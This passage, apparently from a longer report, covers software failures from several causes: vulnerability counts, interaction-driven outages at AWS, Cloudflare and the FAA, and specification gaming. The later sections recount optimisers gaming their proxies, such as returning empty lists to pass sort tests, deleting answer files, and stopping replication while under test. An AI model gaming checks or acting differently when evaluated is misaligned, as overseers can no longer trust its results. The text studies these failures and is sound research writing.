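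Different reporting policies make comparisons between products especially unreliable. Greg Kroah-Hartman (gregkh), a senior kernel developer, listed 2,308 CVEs for Linux in the first half of 2026, 843 for Microsoft and 284 for Apple. The kernel team issues CVEs very freely on the grounds that "any bug could be a security bug" (jericho.blog, 2026), while Kroah-Hartman complained that other companies submit only the ones they feel like submitting. The counts therefore don't show that Linux was eight times as vulnerable as Apple's software.

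The number of recorded vulnerabilities therefore depends on how hard people search and what they report, as well as on the code. A large program with more recorded vulnerabilities than a small one may have more flaws, more people looking for them or a stricter reporting policy. The 2026 surge shows that earlier counts missed a great deal, not that software suddenly became less secure, and nobody yet knows how much remains. Beale examined kernel changes grouped by year and found no sign that any group was running out of bugs.

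### Code written by AI

AI models now write a large share of new software. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, 2026) compares 787,562 pairs of functions in Python, Java and C. Each pair contains a function from an open-source project and an AI-generated version based on the function's docstring, a short description of what it does. The AI versions were roughly half as long and had roughly half as many branches.

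*Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025), an earlier large comparison, also found that AI code was simpler and more repetitive than human-written code. But serious security vulnerabilities were more common in the AI code, which also often contained unused code and leftover debugging instructions. This suggests that low complexity isn't enough to make a program secure.

Defect density can mislead in this comparison because it depends on function length. Suppose the human functions average 40 lines, the AI versions average 20, and one function in ten has a flaw in each group. The AI code then has twice the density, at 5 per thousand lines against 2.5, although a user who calls one function is equally likely to get a flawed one. Shorter code also isn't necessarily more efficient. A docstring rarely mentions every special case, so the human version may be longer because it handles the ones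 left out.

Both studies use tools that scan code for suspicious patterns rather than observing failures. Improta tested GPT models, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder, some of which are much weaker than the coding agents of late 2026. Mistakes are also more likely to go unnoticed when a model writes a single function from a short description than in the work those agents do, because an agent can run its program and revise the code when a test fails.

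## How do large systems fail through the interaction of their parts?

An interaction failure arises from how a system's parts combine, and no single part explains it. People expect more of these failures in larger systems because the number of pairs of parts grows faster than the number of parts. A system with n parts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 parts make 45 pairs and 100 parts make 4,950.

The number of possible combinations grows faster still. A program with 20 on/off settings has 1,048,576 (2^20) configurations, too many for most teams to test. But if a failure depends on only two settings, there are only 760 combinations of values to check, four for each of the 190 pairs of settings. How much this growth matters therefore depends on how many conditions a failure usually needs.

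### Six conditions at most

Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, counted the conditions that had to hold together to trigger each failure. If a microwave oven fails only when the power is "High" and the time is 20 minutes, the count is two. They analysed 329 error reports from the development of a large NASA system for scientific data and compared the results with earlier counts for other software.

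In 109 medical device recalls, testing every pair of settings would have exposed 97% of the flaws, and the most complicated flaw required four conditions to occur together. In early versions of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the failures. No failure in any of the studies required more than six conditions. Kuhn's slides *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (2012) describe a typical example, a device that failed when its altitude adjustment was 0 metres and its flow was below 2.2 litres a minute.

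Of the 342 recalls of software-controlled devices, 233 had records with too little information to count the conditions behind the failure, and some of those failures may have involved more conditions. A failure that needs a dozen conditions may also be too rare to appear in the records. Still, Kuhn and colleagues found no sign that failures in finished products needed rarer combinations of conditions than failures during development, and if anything they needed fewer conditions.

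This helps testers because a single test checks many combinations at once. Each test of the program with 20 settings covers 190 of the 760 pairs of values. Eight well-chosen tests cover them all, and eight are still enough for 35 settings. Covering larger combinations takes more tests, but still far fewer than testing every configuration. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* shows how 13 tests can cover every three-way combination of 10 on/off settings, which have 1,024 configurations.

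Kuhn and colleagues also considered a device with 20 inputs that can each take 10 values. It has 10^20 configurations and 48,450,000 four-way combinations of values. Each test covers 4,845 of these combinations, so covering them all takes at least 10,000 tests, and they estimated that about 20,000 would be enough in practice. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* recommends testing all four-way to six-way combinations for very strong assurance. Testing only pairs can miss many failures. For example, Wolfram's four-state adding machine fails only if the last six binary digits are all 1s.

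The method requires testers to know which inputs matter and what the correct result of each test is. They have to sort continuous quantities, such as temperature, into a few ranges and assume that the program treats every value in a range alike. Kuhn and colleagues also warned that the method may work less well for software whose behaviour depends on the order of events.

### Features that work until someone combines them

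Sometimes the parts can't all do what their specifications require. Suppose a telephone customer has both call waiting and a feature that forwards calls when her line is busy, and somebody rings while she is on the phone. Call waiting requires the exchange to play a tone so that she can answer the new call, while call forwarding requires it to send the caller to another number. Each feature works on its own, but no program can satisfy both specifications.

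Telephone engineers call this problem feature interaction. Fixing the code of either feature won't solve it, because the specification lacks a rule for which feature takes priority. A tester who switches on both features can't tell whether the exchange is behaving wrongly until somebody decides what the customer should get. Each new feature may need such a decision for every existing one. Coding agents face the same problem when they build a program feature by feature.

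Wikipedia provides a larger test of this idea, because volunteers run bots there to repair links, correct spelling and remove vandalism. *Even good bots fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2017) covered 13 language editions over the encyclopedia's first ten years. The researchers counted reverts, which are edits that undo somebody else's edit by restoring an earlier version. On average, a bot on the English Wikipedia had reverted other bots 105 times, while a human editor had reverted other humans 3 times. The researchers concluded that the bots interacted "as unpredictably and as inefficiently as the humans".

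Yasseri, a member of the same team, went further in *Never mind killer robots* (2017), writing that a system's complexity and unpredictability increase exponentially as more individuals join it.

Geiger and Halfaker (2017), both longtime Wikipedia editors, then examined the bots' activity in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* and found that most of the apparent fights were routine maintenance. One was over a page that automatically sends readers to the article on relations between Japan and the United States. In February 2009 an editor added spaces around the dash in the article's title, and a bot called Xqbot updated the page to point to the new title. Seven months later another editor removed the spaces, and DarknessBot updated the page again. This restored the earlier version, so it counted as a revert of Xqbot, although both bots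 had done the same job correctly.

Repairs like this and similar work on links between languages made up 95.8% of the reverts between bots in articles. Geiger and Halfaker estimated that at most 4% of the reverts were real conflicts, and probably only about 0.5%.

One of the real conflicts resembled the telephone problem. Mathbot maintained lists of mathematics articles and wrote every link in a long form, and FrescoBot shortened them. They reverted each other 41 times between April 2010 and October 2012 before anyone noticed. An ordinary bug caused a much faster conflict in 2016. CyberBot II was supposed to add archive links to references but deleted parts of the references instead. AnomieBOT kept restoring them, and the two bots reverted each other 396 times.

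These results do not support exponential growth. Tsvetkova and colleagues found that the number of bots rose over the decade, while the proportion of bot pairs that reverted each other stayed fairly stable or rose slightly. They also suggested that conflict was more likely in editions with fewer bots.

### Perrow's normal accidents

The best-known theory of interaction failures comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that serious accidents are inevitable in some kinds of system, however well people run them. His main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators thought the valve was shut and the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency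 cooling.

Perrow attributed normal accidents to two properties of a system. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot quickly understand. Tight coupling means that one event leads quickly to the next, with little slack, so people have little time to intervene. Perrow expected normal accidents only in systems with both properties, such as nuclear plants. He considered universities complex but loosely coupled, and dams tightly coupled but simple.

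The theory is hard to test because Perrow placed systems on this scale by judgement and gave no way to measure either property. After an accident, almost any system can look complex and tightly coupled. If a nuclear plant runs safely for fifty years, a defender of the theory can say its accident is still to come. Yampolskiy's prediction that an AI will "eventually" fail has the same weakness.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, and three colleagues made a different objection in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009). They agreed that complexity and coupling matter but thought Perrow was too pessimistic, because the only engineering remedy he considered was redundancy (adding backups). Backups bring new interactions, but designers can also remove connections, add slack or eliminate a hazard.

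Leveson also distinguishes safety from reliability, since a system can be unsafe even if every part works. NASA's Mars Polar Lander probably crashed in 1999 because its legs produced a brief, expected signal as they unfolded. Following its specification, the software treated this signal as a touchdown and shut off the engines while the lander was still in the air.

### Amazon Web Services, October 2025

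Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing power and storage, and many of its services depend on a database called DynamoDB. On the night of 19 October 2025, programs in AWS's Northern Virginia region couldn't find DynamoDB because its entry in the domain name system (DNS), which translates names into numerical addresses, was empty.

According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, a program called the DNS Planner regularly writes new plans for these entries. Three copies of another program, the DNS Enactor, put the plans into effect. AWS runs three so that the others can carry on if one fails. That night, two of them interfered with each other:

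1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use and started applying it, but unusual delays held it up.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and a faster Enactor applied one of them to every entry.
3. The slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main entry and replaced the new plan with its old one. It had checked the plan's age only at the start, and the result was now out of date.
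4. The fast Enactor started its routine clean-up, which deletes very old plans. It deleted the one that the slow Enactor had just put into use, and all of DynamoDB's addresses disappeared from the entry.

This also left the system in a state in which no Enactor could apply another plan, so engineers had to repair it by hand.

The Enactor's one-time check was at fault. The Planner, the fast Enactor and the clean-up all did what AWS had built them to do, although the clean-up should arguably have checked whether a plan was in use before deleting it. This was an interaction failure, because one Enactor alone would never have caused it. It also supports Perrow's suspicion of backups, since AWS had added the extra Enactors for resilience. But the failure required only two copies of one program, and such race conditions are a familiar kind of bug.

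Complexity does more to explain why the disruption lasted so long. DynamoDB was working again in less than three hours, but the whole disruption took about fourteen and a half. EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers, uses DynamoDB to keep a temporary lease on each of its physical machines, and many leases had expired during the outage. When DynamoDB returned, EC2's management program tried to renew so many leases at once that the attempts timed out before they finished, and it then queued more attempts without making progress. AWS had no established procedure for this, and engineers eventually got the program working by limiting new requests and restarting some of the machines it ran on.

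New virtual servers could then start again, but a backlog of network updates left some without a working connection. Automatic health checks failed for healthy equipment, so the health-check system removed it from service, then put it back when the next check succeeded. This switching overloaded the system, which took more capacity out of service until engineers turned off the automatic removal. The checks worked as designed, but their designers had not allowed for servers that started before their network connections were ready.

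### Cloudflare, November 2025

Cloudflare passes web traffic between websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. On 18 November 2025, many of its customers' sites showed only an error page for about three hours. Cloudflare (2025) explained that the trouble began with a change to database permissions.

One of Cloudflare's programs estimates whether each visitor is a person or a bot. It bases the estimate on traits called "features", which are listed in a file. Another program regenerates this file every five minutes from a database query. The permission change allowed users to see details of a second set of tables. The query didn't specify a database, so it began to return duplicate entries.

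The bot-detection program had room for 200 features and normally used about 60. The new file exceeded that limit. Cloudflare didn't explain how a file whose entries had "more than doubled" went from about 60 features to over 200. The limit check produced an error that no code handled, so the program crashed. Cloudflare's network had meanwhile copied the file to all its machines.

At first, only part of the database had the new permissions, so good and bad files alternated and the network kept recovering and failing. Engineers suspected an attack, especially when Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosts, happened to go down as well.

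Two parts were at fault. Engineers had written the query on the assumption that it would see only one database, and the program that read the resulting file crashed when the file was too long. The database returned accurate information, the size limit worked, and the distribution system spread the file quickly, as it should when new kinds of bot appear. The system's complexity mainly made the cause harder to find. The mistakes were simple, though few people would have expected a permission change to take websites offline. A tester could have found the crash without the rest of Cloudflare's network by giving the program a file with 201 features.

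According to *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026), Cloudflare had another outage on 20 February 2026 when a clean-up job meant to remove unused blocks of internet addresses treated an empty value as an instruction to remove every block. The job withdrew about 1,100 blocks before engineers stopped it. Haranas's list also includes drone strikes on data centres, a cooling failure and an underground cable fault, so large systems fail for many reasons besides software interactions.

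### Two outages in two days, November 2026

On 12 November 2026, Microsoft's email service went down for nearly a day and left 450 million users without access to their inboxes, as Deutscher (2026) reported in *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*. Microsoft (2026) traced the outage to a hidden Windows defect in a configuration that the service used. Under heavy load, the defect made the servers that handled incoming connections stop responding.

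Three ordinary events had together raised the load on the servers. Planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams chat service had moved to the same servers, and North American use was at its daily peak. Microsoft stated that the servers could normally have coped with all three at once. As servers stopped responding, the system automatically redistributed traffic, as designed. Endicott (2026) reports in *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* that a mechanism meant to contain the damage also failed.

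The Windows defect was at fault, but it did harm only when several events combined. A combination of three conditions is well within the range that Kuhn and colleagues found. The defect may still have been hard for Microsoft to catch, because the newer servers in use proved more vulnerable than those in its test labs, as iTnews reported in *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage*.

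The next day, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures nationwide for almost five hours. Instability had spread to 17 of its 22 centres that control aircraft en route, according to *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026). L3Harris, the contractor responsible for the network, blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, the devices that direct data through a network. It said that replacing a copper circuit with fibre had made the problem worse and that a flood of messages had then overwhelmed the network.

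This may be the clearest recent case of an interaction failure in which every part met its specification. L3Harris said that years of testing had not revealed the incompatibility. HPE, whose equipment L3Harris had installed, said that its device performed "exactly as it was configured and did not fail", as Burke (2026) reported in *L3Harris Technologies*. The transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, said that the new routers had kept working while the flood disrupted Cisco equipment dating from 2001, according to Burke's earlier article *FAA Air Traffic Ground Stop Investigation* (2026). But these companies have an interest in clearing their own products and work of fault. L3Harris has also asked a router manufacturer to change its software, so one of the routers may have had a defect.

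Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, offered a broader explanation for that week's outages, saying that companies were patching vulnerabilities on a much larger scale than before, Deutscher reported. Hurried patches are more likely to go wrong. This would make the pace of change the main problem, not the size of the systems. This explanation is plausible in general but doesn't fit the FAA's case well, because the change there was a planned upgrade, not a security patch.

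### Errors that programs detected and then mishandled

Famous outages are a poor sample, because companies publish detailed reports mostly on the worst ones. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) instead examines a random sample of 198 serious failures that users reported in five widely used systems. Each system stores or processes data on many computers and should keep working if some of them break. Forty-eight of the failures were catastrophic, meaning they affected all or most users.

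The researchers found that 92% of the catastrophic failures followed the same pattern. The software detected a small fault, such as a lost connection, and signalled an error, but the code meant to handle it turned a minor problem into a major one. Cloudflare's outage in November 2025 also followed this pattern.

Many of the mistakes were very simple. In 35% of the catastrophic failures, the error-handling code had one of three faults: it ignored the error or only recorded it, it shut down the whole system for a minor problem, or it was unfinished and still contained a note such as "TODO". One piece of unfinished code left jobs hanging on a cluster of 4,000 machines. In another 23% of the failures, any test that ran the error-handling code would have exposed the mistake.

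The remaining 34% that involved error handling were harder to foresee. In one case, a computer with faulty memory reported almost every block of data it read as damaged. The system accepted these reports without checking the stored copies, which were fine, and marked the blocks as permanently lost for everyone.

The events that triggered failures were more complicated than the mistakes themselves. Of the 198 failures, 77% needed more than one event, such as starting a service or writing a file, although 90% needed no more than three. The order of events mattered in 88% of the failures that needed several. Kuhn and colleagues expected their method to struggle when order matters, because three events can happen in six different orders.

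The 92% figure may exaggerate how often programmers handle errors badly. Yuan and colleagues acknowledged that the study couldn't count errors that software handles correctly, because these don't lead to failure reports. But bad error handling was involved in only 25% of the less serious failures, which suggests that it helps explain why some failures become catastrophic. The researchers also built a tool that searches code for the simplest error-handling mistakes. It found 121 new bugs and 379 bad practices in nine systems, and developers had confirmed or fixed 143 of these by the time of publication.

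Three machines were enough to reproduce 98% of the failures, and only one failure needed more than 1,000. Yuan and colleagues still accepted that larger clusters are more likely to fail, because they run more kinds of work and have more hardware faults. An error that happens once in ten years on each machine would happen about once a day on a cluster of 4,000, and the code that handles it would have to work each time.

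## When does software find a way around its designers' intentions?

The programs behind the AWS and Cloudflare outages each followed fixed steps to a single result, without trying other ways of doing their jobs. A payroll program works the same way. A programmer's mistake may make it pay someone the wrong amount, but it doesn't test thousands of other amounts to see which one scores best.

An optimiser can do something like finding a way around its designers' intentions. It searches many candidates, such as moves in a game, designs for a robot or whole programs, for the one that scores highest on a given measure. The measure is usually a proxy for what the designers want, because they can't easily measure that directly. Specification gaming means scoring well on the proxy without doing what the designers wanted. Researchers also call it reward hacking when the proxy is a training reward or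 a test score.

### One candidate in a thousand

Specification gaming can happen without any intention to cheat. A designer writes a proxy for the intended goal, and the search produces candidates, a few of which score highly without doing what the designer intended. The search keeps those candidates because it compares only scores.

A very short program can do this:

```
best = new_candidate()
for i in range(n - 1):
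    c = new_candidate()
    if score(c) > score(best):
        best = c
```

The search draws n candidates at random and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the score and outscores every candidate that doesn't. The search then ends with an exploit whenever it draws at least one, which has probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| Candidates tried | Chance of ending with an exploit |
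|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% |

Every row uses the same five lines of code, with a cyclomatic complexity of 3. Only the amount of searching changes, and with more of it, the software goes from rarely finding a way around its designers' intentions to almost always finding one.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) points out that the result also depends on how common the exploit is. If only one candidate in a million exploits the flaw, 5,000 tries have a 0.5% chance of including such a candidate.

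More searching can even help if the best honest candidates outscore the exploit. Suppose the exploit scores 90 and one candidate in 10,000 is an honest solution that scores 95. With 1,000 tries, the search ends with the exploit 57% of the time. With 50,000 tries, that falls to 0.7%, because the search almost always finds the better honest solution. A proxy can also be wrong without doing harm. Wahi gives the example of a score that is too high by the same amount for every candidate, which leaves their order unchanged.

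Most real optimisers use earlier results to choose what to try next, rather than drawing candidates at random. An evolutionary algorithm copies the highest scorers with small random changes, scores the copies and repeats. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts by trial and error, and training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. Both methods build on partial successes, including partial exploits, so they can reach solutions that random draws would almost never produce.

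According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the proxies for today's large AI models come from human annotations, AI labels or automatic checks. Developers can also search over prompts without retraining the model. Wahi describes a revised prompt that raised an AI judge's approval rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt made the system use the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the defects the system reported were no more likely to be real.

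### A brick, a boat and a paused game

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov, Heess and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. When they rewarded only a finished stack, the arm didn't learn the task, because random movements almost never produce a stack. So they added smaller rewards for steps along the way, a practice called reward shaping. The arm earned 0.125 for bringing its fingers to the brick, 0.25 for getting the brick at least 3 centimetres above the table, and 1 for stacking it. The researchers reasoned that the brick could be that high only if the arm was holding it.

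In one version, the reward used the wrong point on the brick, and the arm learned to flip the brick over instead of picking it up. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, explain that the reward depended on the height of the brick's bottom face, which is on top when the brick is upside down. In another version, the arm held on to the brick without stacking it, because letting go would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. Popov and colleagues corrected these mistakes, and the final version stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials.

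The best-known case comes from a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. In *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the AI company OpenAI describes training an agent to maximise the game's score, which the researchers assumed would reflect how well it raced. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20% more than human players.

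The flaw came from the course layout as well as the scoring. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been elsewhere or there had been no lagoon. Someone who read only the scoring rule could easily have missed the problem.

Tom Murphy, a programmer, used an even cruder proxy to play games for the Nintendo Entertainment System, a 1980s console with 2,048 bytes of general-purpose memory. Murphy (2013) describes two programs in *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings*. The first uses a short recording of a person playing to find memory locations whose values tend to rise, since these may hold the score or the player's position. The second tries many sequences of button presses and chooses those that would raise these values most.

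This worked well in Super Mario Bros. but badly in Tetris, where the player has to fit falling pieces together to complete rows. Placing a piece earns a few points even if it fits badly, so the program stacked pieces quickly and never completed a row. Just before the next piece would have ended the game, the program paused the game and left it paused.

Murphy had written no rule about pausing. The search could pause the game because the recording included presses of the start button, which also pauses. He suggested that in another game, Bubble Bobble, pausing looked like modest progress because some values in memory, such as the position in the music, kept rising. The same may have happened in Tetris, where every alternative to pausing led to the end of the game.

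Murphy's case is weaker evidence than the other two that software got around its designer's intentions, because he deliberately chose a simple objective to see how far it would go, and he enjoyed the strange results. But pausing the game forever is clearly not playing Tetris well.

### An empty list and a force of zero

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects similar stories from researchers who use evolutionary algorithms. One is about GenProg, which repairs faulty programs by making random changes to their code, running tests on each version, and breeding from the versions that pass the most.

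Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg on a program that sometimes sorted numbers incorrectly. Their tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list has no numbers out of order. The tests did not check that the output contained the same numbers as the input.

Other GenProg experiments had different flaws. In one, a program's score depended on how closely its output matched correct answers stored in files. One program deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave every program full marks. In another, the researchers limited how much processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which used none.

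In 1997, Robert Feldt used an evolutionary algorithm to design software for stopping aircraft that land on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software controls the braking pressure on the drums. Programs scored higher for stopping the aircraft smoothly, with low forces on the aircraft and pilot. Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once.

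The evolved software braked so hard that the force became too large for the simulator to store. The number rolled over to zero, like a car's mileage counter passing its maximum, so the simulator recorded no force when a real aircraft would have been subjected to all of it.

Feldt's scoring rule was reasonable, and the flaw was an ordinary defect in the simulator. An engineer testing sensible braking plans might have used the simulator for years without causing an overflow. The search found the defect quickly because triggering it gave the best possible score. Lehman and colleagues report that Feldt's experience led to ideas for using evolutionary search to find bugs.

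### How complicated were these programs?

Several of the programs were simple for their time. Murphy set out to use an objective that was "not at all smart", though his search used hundreds of hours of processor time. Lehman and colleagues describe a team at the University of Freiburg that applied a simple version of a decades-old evolutionary algorithm to the Atari game Q\*bert. The algorithm found a bug that, after the first level, makes the platforms blink and the score rise rapidly. This raised the record score from about 24,000 to nearly a million. Developers of the original game, who had worked on a different version, didn't know about the bug.

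*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) argues that the chance of a workable hack "increases greatly with the complexity of the agent and its available strategies", just as the chance of bugs increases with the complexity of a program. This is close to the everyday claim that complex software finds ways around its programming. The part about available strategies fits the mechanism well, because a search that covers more strategies is more likely to include one that exploits a flaw. For example, an agent with no pause button can't exploit pausing.

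The comparison with bugs is less convincing. Longer programs tend to have more bugs, but an optimiser can game a proxy even if its own code has no bugs, and five lines of code are enough to run a large search.

The complexity of the simulator or game may matter more than the complexity of the optimiser. Feldt's search and the Q\*bert search exploited defects in code that other people had written, and a larger simulator or game probably has more defects to exploit. Dharna and colleagues make a similar point about games that combine physics, scoring and computer-controlled characters. This is plausible, but the cases don't test it, because nobody ran the same search in simple and complex versions of the same game and counted the exploits.

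### When is a proxy safe to optimise?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned this question into mathematics. A policy is a rule for what an agent does in each situation, and its return, J, is the total reward it can expect to collect. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which switching from π to π′ raises the proxy return and lowers the true return:

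J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and a search can't make things worse by improving the proxy score.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. For each room, in that order, the table's first column gives the value to the owner of having it clean, and the second gives the robot's reward for cleaning it.

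| True values | Proxy rewards | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes |

When the robot is rewarded only for cleaning the attic, it earns more by cleaning the attic than by cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the other two. When a clean kitchen is worth 3 to the owner, the proxy gives a reward of 2 for cleaning the attic and bedroom and only 1 for cleaning the kitchen, although the owner values the attic and bedroom together at 2.5. Small changes to the numbers determine whether a proxy is safe, and safe proxies don't look obviously different from unsafe ones.

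Even the safe proxies in the table stop being safe if the robot can act at random. In the first row, for example, a robot that tosses a coin each day to decide whether to clean the attic, and does nothing else, earns an average reward of 0.5 for work with a true value of 0.5. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen earns no reward but does work worth 1. The coin-tossing robot therefore earns more reward, even though the owner prefers the other one.

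Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all policies, including random ones, a proxy reward is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards rates all policies equally.

The argument is simplest for an agent that can choose at random between whole policies. Suppose the proxy and the true reward agree on the best policy and the worst one. If the agent chooses the best with probability p and the worst otherwise, the return of this mixture rises steadily with p on both measures. Suppose another policy matches the mixture with p = 60% on true return but the one with p = 80% on proxy return. It then has a higher proxy return and a lower true return than the 70% mixture, so the proxy is hackable. The proxy is unhackable only if every policy matches the same mixture on both measures, and then the two measures rank all policies identically.

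For a finite set of policies, however, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither useless nor identical in its ranking to the true reward, unless the policies differ only in how far they go in a single direction. In that case, any reward that isn't useless ranks the policies either in the same order as the true reward or in the reverse order. Skalse and colleagues stated the theorem without this exception, a gap that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects.

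The theorem proves that a bad switch exists, but a search may not make it. Skalse and colleagues stress that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking" and call their definition arguably too strict, because it counts a proxy as hackable even if the only policies the proxy scores wrongly are ones no search would find. They note that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way, so it hardly matters that the dishwashing reward would give it no credit for that.

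*Correlated Proxies* (2024) also finds the definition too restrictive and proposes judging the result against a threshold. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a version in which a proxy is hackable if it is correlated with the true reward under some reference policy, but the policy that scores best on the proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy. Suppose the robot with the attic-only reward ends up cleaning just the attic every day. Optimising the proxy has made the robot worse if it used to clean two rooms a day on average, but better if it used to clean one room every other day, even though the proxy is far from perfect.

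### Did the programs only do as they were told?

A sceptic can reply that the objective was badly written in all these cases, and that each program followed its instructions exactly. Krakovna and colleagues largely agree, attributing specification gaming to mistakes in specifying the task rather than to any flaw in the learning algorithm. This is consistent with Samuel's view that a program's output contains only what people have put into it.

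But a badly written objective is often harmless until something searches for high scores on it. The sorting test that GenProg passed with an empty list would probably have been good enough for human programmers, who would hardly submit a program that returns nothing. The overflow in Feldt's simulator did no harm while people simulated normal landings. Both failures were caused by the search as well as the flaw.

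Sometimes the objective is right and the flaw is elsewhere. Dharna and colleagues quote Jakob Foerster, who helped to train agents to win small battles in the game StarCraft II. Rewards rose during training as the agents learned to run out of the area in which they controlled their units. The game's built-in AI then took over and won the battles for them. The team had thought that the agents were learning to fight.

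When software exploits a flawed objective, the designer's first attempt to fix the objective often fails. Lehman and colleagues describe how Peter Krcah tried to evolve simulated creatures that jump. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached, and some evolved into tall towers that didn't move. He then scored them by how far the block that started lowest rose above the ground. Some creatures evolved a long pole topped with heavy blocks, kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and toppled over head first. This swung the foot high into the air and raised their scores almost tenfold, though they hadn't jumped.

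Charles Ofria wanted to stop self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he tested each mutant separately and removed any that were faster than their parents. The programs evolved to recognise the test's inputs and stop copying while it ran. When he made those inputs match the normal ones, the programs began to use their speed-up at random, so some passed the test and copied themselves faster afterwards. He finally succeeded by tracking copying rates along each family line and removing faster programs as they ran.

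Both men could see the loophole, unlike a designer who doesn't know that one exists. Lehman and colleagues also warn that such flaws look more obvious in hindsight. Dharna and colleagues report that experienced researchers expect most reward functions to have loopholes, so they test each new function repeatedly and even then don't trust it. The researchers who used GenProg eventually got properly repaired programs by changing the score or banning certain actions. They could try several times because a failed run did no damage.

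Designers often use a search to find solutions they didn't foresee, so they can't simply ban all such solutions. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in a game remembered for its 37th move, which broke the conventions human players learn. Krakovna and colleagues place that move and the flipped brick at opposite ends of one spectrum and say there is no objective way to tell the two kinds of solution apart. The difference lies in what the designers wanted, which affects the search only through the proxy.

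### Can a list of examples show that this happens reliably?

Researchers often collect cases of specification gaming in lists. Krakovna and colleagues had gathered around 60 by 2020. Lehman and colleagues published 32 stories, not all of them about gaming. Dharna and colleagues added 26 from newer kinds of AI, 16 of which nobody had documented before. These lists show that specification gaming can happen in many kinds of system, but not how often it happens.

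People choose which cases go into these collections. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for anecdotes, received 90 and kept what they called the "greatest hits". The page that introduces the 60-case list, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, invites readers to submit cases through a form and accepts only behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". The list leaves out training runs in which the agent behaved as intended, so it doesn't show whether the 60 cases came from 600 runs or six million.

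The lists also miss many cases. Lehman and colleagues explain that scientific papers usually report only the final, successful experiments, so flaws that researchers fixed along the way go unmentioned. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) observes that most cases are discovered only because somebody noticed them after the fact. Exploits that nobody noticed can't be listed. The lists therefore leave out both failures and successes, in unknown proportions.

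Software that searches for a high score does not always exploit a flaw in the score. Krcah's first score had the same loophole in every run, but most runs produced small creatures that really jumped, and motionless towers appeared only occasionally. In its article about the boat, OpenAI likewise wrote of imperfect proxies that "often this works well".

Murphy's paper is more useful than a list in one respect, because he reported all seven games he tried, including the successes and the ordinary failures. The program used the pause button to escape trouble in two of them, Tetris and Bubble Bobble, and in Bubble Bobble it resumed play when a good move turned up. In a karate game it simply did badly, because winning means reducing the opponent's health and Murphy's objective could track only values that go up. Seven games are too few to give a reliable rate of such workarounds.

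Planned experiments can measure how often optimising an imperfect proxy goes wrong. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested many environments, each with a true reward and an imperfect proxy for it, and found that true performance first rose and then fell "with high probability" as the proxy was optimised harder. Skalse and colleagues report that a team led by Pan built imperfect proxies by hand for nine settings in 2022, and that optimising them led to reward hacking in five. Researchers made these proxies imperfect on purpose, so the results don't show how often designers fail when they try to get the proxy right.

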